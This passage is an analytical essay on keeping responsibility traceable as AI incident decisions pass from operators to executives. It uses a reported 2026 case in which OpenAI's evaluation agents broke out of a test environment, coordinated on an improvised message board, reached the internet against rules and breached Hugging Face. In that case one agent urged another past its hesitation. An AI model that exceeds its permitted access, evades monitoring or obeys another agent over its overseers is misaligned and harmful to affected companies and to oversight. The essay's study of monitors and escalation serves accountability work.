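# Keeping responsibility traceable as decisions pass from operators to incident leads to executives during an AI incident

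## What it takes for responsibility to be traceable

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or breaches a limit set for it, and which calls for a response. One person rarely decides that response alone. Whoever first sees the problem passes it to a specialist, the specialist takes part of it to senior management, and months later a regulator or a court may ask why the system kept running for so long. Responsibility is traceable if the people asking can follow each important decision back to someone with the authority to make it, and can learn what that person knew and why they chose as they did. This property has no settled name. Most of the scholarship that explains it comes from political science and the philosophy of computing, and much of it predates the AI systems in question.

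Three human roles recur. The operator runs or monitors the AI system, or responds to its alerts. The incident lead, called the incident commander in some organizations, is in charge of the response. The executive is a senior officer who can commit the whole organization, for example to a shutdown or a public disclosure. In a small company, one person may fill all three roles. A handoff occurs when one person or team passes a decision, or the information it is based on, to another. An escalation is a handoff to a person or team with more authority.

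An incident usually starts with an alert. An operator works out whether the alert points to a real problem, then does nothing, fixes the problem or escalates it. If the operator escalates it, the incident lead gathers facts, contains the damage, and refers decisions beyond the lead's authority to the executives. Repair comes next, and then a review, often by people who were not there.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dates the early signs to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring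 tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on July 5, responders took a compromised internal service offline and revoked credentials. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

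### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question "Who was responsible for leaving that evaluation running on June 27?" has four meanings, and people arguing after an incident can easily shift from one to another.

Someone causes an outcome when their act or omission makes a difference to it. The on-call advice helped cause the run to continue, though stopping the run might not have prevented the July intrusion, which used a separate vulnerability after evaluations had resumed. A task is a job that falls to someone, as investigating the alert fell to the responders. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision. The most important one in an AI incident is stop authority, the right to pause or shut down the system without further approval. On-call staff can advise against stopping a run without having the right to stop it, and OpenAI's narrative of June 27 includes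 only the advice. Accountability means having to explain and justify one's decisions to someone entitled to ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences.

One person can have any of these without the others. Hill (2026) points out in a theoretical article, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, that a person may hold authority with little information, contribute expertise with no authority, or have to answer for a process whose design they cannot alter. Legal liability is also separate. People frequently confuse responsibility with it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, and a search for whoever must pay can distract from the question of who decided.

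### Accountability needs a forum

This definition of accountability follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) concerns the European Union, where critics saw public power growing faster than the means of checking it. He wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official was accountable at all. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and defend their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences as a result. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

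Account-giving then runs in three stages:

- Information: the actor tells the forum what they did and, after a failure, offers explanations and justifications.
- Debate: the forum questions whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate.
- Judgement and consequences: these range from fines and dismissal to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

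Scholars disagree about whether the last stage belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the broader term "consequences" to "sanction" so that the definition covers bodies such as ombudsmen, who often get results without formal power to punish.

By this standard, publishing an incident report is not enough for accountability. Transparency gives a forum material to work with, but on Bovens's account it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. OpenAI's technical report covers much of the first stage. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, assessed the agents' behaviour and published their own findings, which partly covers the second. The press acted as an informal forum. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some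 early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Bovens would count bad publicity as an informal consequence. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes accountability as a mechanism of this sort from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organization. The virtue may be all a company offers when it promises to "be accountable" after an incident.

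Under the framework, everyone in the middle of a chain of delegation is both actor and forum. The operator answers to the incident lead, who answers to the executive, who answers to a board or a regulator. An incident lead who never learned why the operator left an alert alone cannot explain it to anyone higher up.

### Many hands

Even if the forum exists and asks its questions, it may still find nobody to blame. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, restates the usual conditions for blame, which are that a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and that the person did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.

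Those conditions may be split among the people in the chain. An operator who saw the trouble may have had no authority to stop the system. The incident lead ran the response but may never have heard about the warning. The executive could have shut everything down but learned of the problem only after it was over. All three have excuses, which may all be true. Thompson describes the same split among the people who shape organizations, where those who knew about a defect may not have been those with the power to fix it.

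Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility within an organization. It can treat the organization as a single actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual on what he or she contributed. Thompson's 1980 article rejects the second and third approaches, the hierarchical and the collective, as distortions of responsibility. Bovens considers individual judgement by far the most adequate morally, but it is also the most demanding. A regulator can fine a company without knowing which employee decided what, but somebody has to reconstruct the separate decisions to judge the employees fairly or to find out which role needs redesigning.

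Thompson thinks this problem is less hopeless than it sounds and gives two ways to narrow it. The first is to describe the outcome more specifically. Although no particular person caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, someone may well have caused the failure to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. The equivalent here would be to ask who was responsible for the decision to resume evaluations on July 7 rather than for the intrusion as a whole. The second is to accept ignorance as an excuse less readily. An executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's lapse, because some patterns of fault are common enough that a competent official should expect them. Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong. For the remainder, he proposes naming overseers in advance and making them answerable for the organization's structure,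 though he admits that this involves still more people.

### Barriers that computers add

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing makes this worse, and named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four barriers and updates them for machine learning.

The first barrier is many hands. In Nissenbaum's version, the most visible causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". The second is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this excuse easier to use, because some error is expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that is 94% accurate in testing. Its developers can call each wrong diagnosis expected, and if accuracy later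 drops, they can call that a bug, when the real cause may be negligence. The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability: software companies keep the rights of owners but disclaim the responsibility, typically in their terms of service.

Cooper and colleagues are concerned mainly with how people build and deploy such systems, so applying the barriers to incident response is an extension, though they fit uncomfortably well. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes agents able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is a fair description of the immediate cause, but it doesn't identify who decided to run the evaluation with reduced safeguards, who decided on June 27 to let it continue, or who decided on July 7 to start again.

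### Five questions

Taken together, these accounts give a working test. For every consequential decision in an incident, an outsider should be able to establish:

1. Who held the decision?
2. From when did they hold it?
3. What did they know at the time?
4. Why did they choose as they did?
5. What did they pass on, and to whom?

The first two questions deal with the problem of many hands, including times when two people each think the other is in charge. The next two correspond to Thompson's excuses and to Bovens's demand for justification. The last is included because when one person leaves something out, the next person doesn't know about it. "Consequential" decisions have to include decisions not to act, which are the easiest to lose track of because nothing visibly happens. A decision record, written at the time and stating who decided what, when, on what evidence and for what reasons,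 would directly provide most of the answers the test requires. Without one, investigators depend on what people remember after the outcome is known.

OpenAI's account of June 27 only partly meets the test. It identifies a role (the on-call response staff) and a date, but its narrative of that day does not identify who had the right to stop the run. It is fairly clear what the responders knew. They had linked the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The narrative gives no reason for the advice. As for what they passed on, OpenAI writes that the message board was not apparent to the leaders of the response on July 5. By then two groups at the company had come across it, the team in late May and the responders in June.

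Hill observes that a record can identify who signed a decision without explaining the grounds the signer accepted, and that a richly documented process can hide where authority sits. Thompson gives an example of each problem. When a leader publicly "takes responsibility" for a failure, everyone can see where authority lay, but the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for whoever made the actual choices often stops. The 567-page report of the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 is full of events and evidence, but it describes management failures in phrases such as "information was not shared", so a reader can't tell who failed to share it.

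The commission did this on purpose. One of its co-chairs said later that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart, which was probably true of a body with members from both parties. Thompson finds the decision understandable but still thinks the commission gave up too much, since nobody can redesign a role without knowing what its holder decided and what alternatives they had. That argument holds even for people with no interest in punishment. There is also a limit to how much detail is useful. Hill argues that making an executive reconstruct every operation of a model would be neither feasible nor especially informative. The executive needs to know which premises mattered, what doubts remained, and who could intervene.

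### What AI changes

All of this applies to other incidents too, but the first difference with AI is speed. In the Hugging Face case, an agent found usable credentials on July 10, and by July 12 agents had administrator-level access to parts of the platform. OpenAI's alert came a week after that, so no human in its chain could make decisions about the intrusion while it was under way. OpenAI now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which would mean that whoever sets the rules makes some decisions before an incident begins.

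Behaviour that fits none of the responders' existing categories may also have no obvious owner. OpenAI opened the July 5 event as a security incident and responded reasonably for one, blocking the route, removing the credentials and rebuilding the service. But agents were also cooperating through a channel nobody had given them. This was a different sort of problem, and OpenAI says the people involved did not yet understand its wider implications. The company is still reviewing how it responds to what it calls alignment incidents, in which a model in training or evaluation pursues something other than what its developers intended.

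Finally, machines now take part in the chain. They can write the summaries that incident leads and executives rely on, and Hill expects their speed and volume to make lost caveats more likely, though he offers no measurements. They can also pass decisions to one another, which raises the philosophers' worry about a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no human can fairly be held responsible. During the intrusion, one agent hesitated, reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Investigators could recover this exchange, but no person with the right to authorize the act took part in it.

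## Triage and the decision to escalate

People at OpenAI had several chances to step in before one agent told another to go ahead. Each chance began with triage, when someone looked at a sign of trouble and decided what it meant.

The operator on duty first classifies the alert, which may come from a monitoring tool or a colleague. It might be a software fault, an outside attack, a test working as intended, or a model doing something nobody asked for. The operator then checks whether the alert meets the threshold, the level of seriousness at which someone with more authority must be told.

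The category an operator assigns to an alert determines the threshold for escalating it. Automated scanning of a company's internal network is an emergency if an intruder is doing it but routine if it is part of a security test. An operator who picks the wrong category can follow every later rule and still close an alert that an executive needed to see.

Escalation thresholds also tend to drift upward. Colleagues notice a false alarm at once because they lose an evening to it, but nobody notices when an operator fails to escalate a real problem unless harm follows and someone traces it back. The complaints therefore come mostly from people who were woken up for nothing, which puts pressure on operators to escalate less.

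### How a decision not to escalate disappears

When an operator escalates a problem, the incident lead also knows about it, has a timestamped message, and will probably open a file. If the operator closes the alert instead, the only trace may be a changed status in a monitoring tool, and nobody else can recall the problem because nobody else was told about it.

Often the people involved don't think of continuing a run as a decision. Someone on call says that an evaluation looks fine to continue, meaning only to give an opinion, but the team running it believes that someone has dealt with the matter. Because the evaluation is already running, it continues without anyone having to approve it. If someone asks a month later who decided to continue, both sides can honestly point to the other.

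OpenAI's published account shows traces of this. The company's technical report, which runs to 37 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), ends with a table of key events, many of them timed to the minute. The table lists when agents created an administrator account on July 19 and when responders deleted it. It also lists when responders opened the July 5 security incident, rebuilt the affected service, and began stopping evaluations. It has no row for the internal team's observation in late May, the June 27 alert, the advice that the run need not stop, or the restart on July 7.

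OpenAI describes all of these in the body of the report and presents the table as a list of technical events, so this isn't concealment. But OpenAI's blog post summarising the findings, published the same day, leaves out June 27. Someone who read only the post would not learn that, two weeks before the attack, responders had traced the agents' activity to an evaluation, or that the evaluation had continued.

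### Fifty-five days

By OpenAI's account, its staff first noticed the agents' behaviour about 55 days before they connected it to Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did | Days to next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using the message board; agents on the internet against the rules | Unknown | 32 |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | Advised that the run need not stop | 8 |
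| July 5 | An outage, then signs of an administrator-level compromise | Opened a security incident and took the service offline | 2 |
| July 7 | A rebuilt service with new restrictions | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations | 12 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping evaluations the same day | 1 |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face | |

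The agents had left their first note on May 12, so people noticed fairly quickly, within about two weeks. What happened next is the least clear part of the story, because OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told anyone. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, but this doesn't prove that the team kept quiet. It may have reported the behaviour to a research manager who took it for a fault in the training setup, or sent a message that nobody acted on.

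The delay mattered more than it would have with an ordinary software fault, which usually doesn't get worse if left alone for a month. The model that later drove the intrusion was in training while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising channels of this kind, and that the more serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the model. Leaving the behaviour alone probably gave the model more practice at it.

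By June 27 the situation was worse than the on-call staff seem to have realised. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplied them with software and created two accounts for themselves. On June 29, agents began running their own code on the service. OpenAI writes that responders investigated again on July 5, "this time" finding evidence of an unauthorized account, which suggests that they had not found one in June.

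The responders had explained where the scanning came from, but that did not establish that it was harmless. Their advice may still have been reasonable given what they saw. ExploitGym, the evaluation being run, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws, so they could easily have taken network scanning for a normal part of the test. This is a guess, since OpenAI does not give their reasoning. The word "advised" also implies that someone else received the advice and made the final decision, but OpenAI does not identify that person.

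On July 5 the service went down because the agents had used it so heavily, and responders discovered the compromise while trying to restore it. They had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild also cleared the live system's message board, which was the clearest sign that agents were cooperating, before the response leaders understood it. Responders did preserve the old system's storage. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

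That restart is the easiest decision in the chain to overlook, and perhaps the most important. Unlike letting a run continue, restarting required somebody to act. Whoever approved it presumably judged the repairs sufficient, but the repairs did not address the agents' tendency to look for other routes. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what the conditions for restarting were.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had breached its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone suspected its agents at that point. According to OpenAI, even the alert on July 19 did not indicate a link between its agents and the breach. Credentials in the agents' files revealed the link nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

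### Recklessness and hindsight

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on September 9. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless".

OpenAI conceded more in its August 26 blog post than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, conceding only that one was possible. In the blog post, it wrote "should have" instead, acknowledging that it fell short of some unspecified standard. It also said that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

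The appeal to hindsight is partly fair. In June, nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack on another company, and an on-call engineer could not reasonably be expected to predict one from a network scan. But OpenAI's staff did not need hindsight to recognise what they watched in late May, when agents used the internet without permission. This breached a limit OpenAI itself had set, so it was already an AI incident under the definition used here.

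Recklessness is harder to prove. In American criminal law it usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so someone must have been aware of the risk. Hawley argues that OpenAI knew its agents were behaving badly and let them carry on. This is true of the company as a whole, but it may not be true of any one person in it, because the team that saw the forbidden internet access, the staff who gave the advice in June and the leaders who handled the July outage may each have known only part of what was happening. The published evidence supports a finding that OpenAI missed warnings, but it can't show whether anyone understood the danger and ignored it.

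The outside review by METR and Redwood Research doesn't settle this either, although Hawley cites it. MeriTalk (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the period from July 7 to July 13. They did not review OpenAI's own investigation or determine when the company became aware of the unauthorized behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the period under review. In a letter citing the New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accuses the company of dictating the terms of the audit.

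Whatever the motive for the choice of dates, that week contains most of what the agents did to Hugging Face but almost none of the decisions people at OpenAI made. The late-May observation, the June 27 advice and the July 5 response came before it, the July 19 alert came after it, and only the restart fell within it. METR took no payment for the review, which studied the agents' behavior in detail but was not designed to explain the behavior of OpenAI's staff.

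Hawley's questions address the gap. He asked for a complete timestamped timeline, internal communications and incident records, and the reasons for the decisions to continue evaluating after early signs of trouble. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, count 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. No public reporting shows that OpenAI answered them. Hawley held a hearing the day before the deadline, and Krishnan's (2026) account of it, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, does not mention a reply.

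OpenAI may have answered privately. Its public response to the investigation, quoted in CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, was that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It had responded similarly to Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives. In a follow-up letter, Casar called OpenAI's August 31 reply insufficient, complaining that it pointed him to published material and did not include the logs he wanted (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

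Other forums may do better. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by late August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) identifies the incoming chair of the parent committee of Hawley's subcommittee as Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who plans an early hearing on AI risks.

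Hawley also wants to make companies criminally liable for recklessness. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a proposal under which prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Because liability would depend on what a company knew, triage records would become important evidence. The law could also give a company a reason to withhold worrying observations from the people whose knowledge would count as the company's, unless it also required the company to escalate them.

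### Why the behaviour looked ordinary

The agents' behaviour didn't clearly belong to either security or alignment, so people in both fields could find it unremarkable. Security teams look for intruders, stolen credentials and damaged systems, while alignment teams look for deception or cheating in what a model does.

The scanning on June 27 could look routine to both security responders and alignment researchers. It came from inside the company, during a test that was supposed to involve hacking, and alignment researchers were used to agents hunting for shortcuts. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, where a model earns its score in a way the designers did not intend, and describes combating it as a constant effort. Most of the cheating it sees is no worse than finding answers on public websites. Someone who understood both security and alignment might have worried that a model would treat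 the company's own infrastructure as another shortcut. OpenAI now accepts that recognising such cases can take several specialist teams.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a second explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets that the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, so the standard loosened a little at a time. Vaughan concluded that this did not require anyone to break the rules or be indifferent to safety.

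OpenAI's summer could be read the same way. Agents broke a limit in May, and nothing terrible happened. They did it again in June, and responders found an explanation. After the July outage, the company repaired the service and started again.

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits OpenAI's account of the July response better than her idea of normalization does. Structural secrecy is the way an organization's division of labour keeps people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. The people who ran the July response apparently had no earlier judgement about the message board to build on, because they did not know it existed. Normalization describes a group of people who see the same problem repeatedly and talk themselves into living with it, and OpenAI's account gives no evidence that any one group did this. Normalization is a more plausible explanation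 of how researchers came to regard reward hacking in general, since the company had years of mostly harmless examples.

The two explanations call for different remedies. People who have grown used to a warning sign need a fixed threshold that they cannot reinterpret during an incident, or a reviewer who hasn't grown used to the sign, whereas people who never heard about it need a way to find out. If OpenAI's problem was mainly structural secrecy, telling responders to be more cautious would not have helped much.

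### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's reforms address both problems. The company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate (severity triggers) and the response each severity level requires. Its examples of triggers are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or between separate runs, and bypassing another company's security controls.

OpenAI has also expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of trouble. The monitors did not cover the evaluations involved in the intrusion. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe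 alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

Once the page goes out, the teams have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule reverses the burden of proof, since on-call staff in June apparently needed a reason to stop the run.

OpenAI says it will clarify who can pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration in a misalignment incident. Somebody approved restoration on July 7.

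Several of these reforms were unfinished when OpenAI announced them. Under the heading "Changes made", the company says it is developing the severity triggers and a tool for halting evaluations across the company. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It has not published which role will hold each decision right.

The incident allows a rough test of the design. On July 19, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping evaluations at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of the machines underneath the test environment. If both new half-hour limits had been in place and run their full length, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents began reading the secrets. This assumes staff would have treated the alert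 as severe and could have halted every relevant run at once. It also assumes the rule would have applied, which is uncertain because the alert came from a cybersecurity tool and OpenAI describes the 30-minute limit in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors.

June 27 is a harder case for the rule because the responders had an explanation for the scanning. If the rule had been in force and they had traced the scanning to ExploitGym within 20 minutes, they might have closed the alert as a false positive and still complied in full. The severity triggers would have done more than a time limit, which does little against a wrong classification. The responders had found agents using an improvised message board, and OpenAI's list of examples includes unauthorized coordination, so that trigger would have required them to escalate even if they thought the scanning was innocent.

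OpenAI's own evidence for the reforms is a replay of the incident, from which it estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but the real alert came on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and a faster alarm would not have fixed what went wrong that day. The replay also benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors used in its investigation with this type of behaviour in mind. A better test would be a later incident for which the company published when the alert came, when somebody paused the activity, and who approved the restart.

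### The cost of false alarms

A rule that makes people pause when in doubt will sometimes cause unnecessary pauses. How many of these a company should tolerate depends on how much harm a pause causes and how much it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm caused by pausing. A pause is worth it when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is a hundred times *C*, responders should pause whenever they think there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is real. This policy could be right even if most pauses turned out to be unnecessary.

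This favours OpenAI's rule, because a short pause in an internal evaluation usually does much less harm than a breach of another company. But after the intrusion, OpenAI suspended some of its training for longer, and it reports significant costs and delays to its research. If responders know that a pause tends to last for weeks, they will want much stronger evidence before they start one. A company can reduce this reluctance by deciding in advance who may approve a restart and on what grounds.

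The number of alerts is a separate difficulty. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day, and ten of them contain something serious. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Staff receive about 109 alerts a day, roughly one every 13 minutes, of which nine are real. By the arithmetic above, every alert justifies a pause. But assessing each one for the full half hour would keep more than two teams busy around the clock, and those teams would learn that over 90% of alerts come to nothing. They would then come to see alerts as normal, which would be a reasonable response to their experience.

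Severity levels are supposed to limit the load on responders by reserving overnight pages for a small group of behaviours. They help only if the monitor can tell those behaviours apart from the rest. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for its monitors, so outsiders can't judge how heavy the load on its responders is.

The company can work out that rate by counting the pauses that turned out to be unnecessary. Finding the misses is harder, because someone has to review a sample of closed alerts and check whether staff were right to close them. This is possible only if the people who closed the alerts wrote down why.

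## Transferring command from one person to another

When an operator escalates an alert, the incident lead may take over the decision about what to do or leave it with the operator. A lead can also delegate a decision, for example by telling an engineer to choose which credentials to revoke. An operator who asks a specialist what some network scanning might mean is only getting advice, and still has to decide what to do.

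Confusing advice with escalation can leave nobody in charge, as when people treat an on-call opinion that a run looks safe as a decision to continue it. It can also put two people in charge. Suppose an operator asks an incident lead about the scanning and wants only an opinion. The lead thinks the operator is asking them to decide, and tells the evaluation team to carry on. An hour later the operator, who still thinks the decision is theirs, starts shutting the run down.

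Cutover's *Why “humans in the loop” isn’t optional* (2026) claims that in fast-moving incidents people commonly assume someone else has made a decision, or treat AI-generated actions as already approved. That is plausible, but Cutover sells incident-response software and offers no data. The easiest precaution is for the person raising the problem to say whether they want a decision or an opinion.

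An incident lead who delegates a decision to an engineer still has to explain why they chose that engineer and why they did or didn't intervene later.

### How emergency services do it

US emergency services have a standard procedure for transferring command of a whole response. It is part of the Incident Command System, which dates from the 1970s and followed a series of catastrophic fires, according to *ICS-200* (2008), a student manual from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). An incident normally has one commander and a set of standard jobs beneath them, so that people who have never met can work together. Command is often transferred because the first officer to arrive takes it and may be quite junior.

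FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview* and FEMA's *Transfer of Command (Continued)* describe most of the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The outgoing commander gives the incoming one a complete briefing, face to face if possible.
2. A written summary backs up the briefing. FEMA's standard form for this, Form 201, covers the situation and the actions taken so far.
3. The incoming commander accepts command.
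4. The two agree when the transfer takes effect, and someone records the time.
5. They announce the change to everyone working on the incident.

Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* gives the example of a house fire. The officer on the first engine takes command and starts the attack. A battalion chief arrives, gets a quick briefing, and confirms over the radio that they have been briefed and are assuming command. In the same message, the chief puts the engine officer in charge of operations. With that one message, the chief accepts command, marks the time of the transfer, and announces it to the crews. The outgoing commander also gets a definite job, so the crews don't have two people who seem to be in charge.

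The effective time of a handover matters most to whoever reviews the incident later. On July 19, OpenAI's agents began reading stored secrets in the hours between the alert and the first stopped evaluations. If one incident lead had handed over to another that afternoon, a reviewer would need the exact time to know which of them to ask about the secrets, because each might sincerely remember the other being in charge.

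Google adapted the Incident Command System for software outages. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones et al., 2016), a book by the company's engineers, describes a handoff at the end of the working day, perhaps by phone or video to a colleague in another location. The outgoing commander says outright that the other person is now in charge and stays on the call until that person firmly acknowledges it, so an unanswered message doesn't transfer command. Someone then tells everyone else working on the incident. Google's engineers often can't meet in person, so they depend more on the spoken acknowledgement than a fire crew does.

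Google also has the commander hold every role they have not delegated. If nobody has been assigned to talk to customers, the commander is responsible for doing so. A reviewer can therefore identify who held a neglected task even if nobody assigned it.

FEMA's and Google's instructions rest on experience rather than controlled trials. Announcing who is in charge is unlikely to make matters worse, but readers can't tell from these texts how many failures it prevents.

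### Rank and knowledge

A clean transfer settles who is in charge, but that person may not know the most about the incident. Scholars disagree about how much that matters. Groenendaal and colleagues describe some who want a hierarchical chain of command in large emergencies, with temporary authority over people from several organizations, and others who want to decentralize decisions.

A single chain of command makes the most sense when people's actions can interfere with each other. One team may wipe a server that another team needs as evidence, and neither will know unless someone is directing both. Decentralizing is most justified when the facts change faster than people can report them upward. An AI incident can have both features, so using one structure for the whole response is probably a mistake.

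Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The incident command system*, examined how one fire department coped with the same problem. They built a theory from what they found there instead of testing a prediction. They concluded that a highly bureaucratic system could still be flexible and reliable. They attributed this to the department's ability to change its structure as an incident developed, its support for improvisation within limits, and its ways of keeping everyone's understanding of the incident up to date.

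Some structural changes were ordinary, such as moving people between well-defined jobs. In a more striking practice, which Bigley and Roberts call "authority migrating," people who knew more about a problem than their superiors could make the decisions about it.

This helps the response but can mislead a later investigation. For example, the researcher who trained a model may be the only person who understands why its agents are leaving each other notes. Everyone defers to her, so she effectively decides that the run can continue. The organization chart still shows the incident lead as the decision-maker, and a regulator who relies on it will question the wrong person. The lead can avoid this by saying openly that the researcher will judge what the notes mean and the lead will decide whether to stop the run, or that the researcher will do both.

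Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, found authority moving differently at a trauma centre that admits more than 7,000 patients a year. They interviewed 33 staff and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat some 175 patients. Leadership belonged to three positions: the attending surgeon, who was the most senior; a fellow, who had finished a residency and was doing an extra year of training; and the resident assigned to the patient. When the researchers asked who the leader was, most staff named all three, while others named one or two. Yet only one of the three was expected to direct treatment at any moment.

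The senior doctors repeatedly handed that role down and took it back. In one case, an attending surgeon sat about eight feet from the bed, making notes, while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon walked over, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and procedures, and returned to his chair. The exchange took a few minutes.

Senior doctors were more likely to take over when a case was urgent or unfamiliar. They delegated more when they trusted the junior doctor and were confident they could fix any mistake. Personality also mattered, because some liked more control than others. One fellow described the aim as giving residents enough freedom to make mistakes, but not enough to seriously harm the patient.

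Klein and colleagues saw few conflicts over who was leading. They credit this partly to a strict hierarchy in which a fellow could overrule a resident but never the reverse, and partly to written routines for the first minutes of treatment. Experienced nurses were another safeguard because, although formally junior to the residents, they would fetch the attending surgeon if a resident was making mistakes.

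Klein and colleagues provide good evidence of how the system worked, but only weak evidence on whether it worked better than another. They studied a single centre and did not try to explain why some teams did better than others. In the second round of interviews, they showed people their draft conclusions and asked whether they were right, which tends to invite agreement. They don't claim that the system is the best way to lead a trauma team.

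An AI company would struggle to copy the trauma centre's way of transferring command in any case. At the trauma centre, rank and expertise went together, so when a senior doctor arrived, the most skilled person took charge. An executive who takes over an AI incident because it is urgent and unfamiliar may understand the model less well than the person they replace. The change of command was also visible at the trauma centre, because everyone in the room noticed when an attending surgeon came to the bedside and the resident stepped aside. Responders in a chat channel can't see each other, so someone has to announce the change. The announcement also leaves reviewers a record, which stepping aside does not.

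### When automation hands back control

Sometimes control passes from a machine to people, with no outgoing commander to brief them. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The aircraft stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

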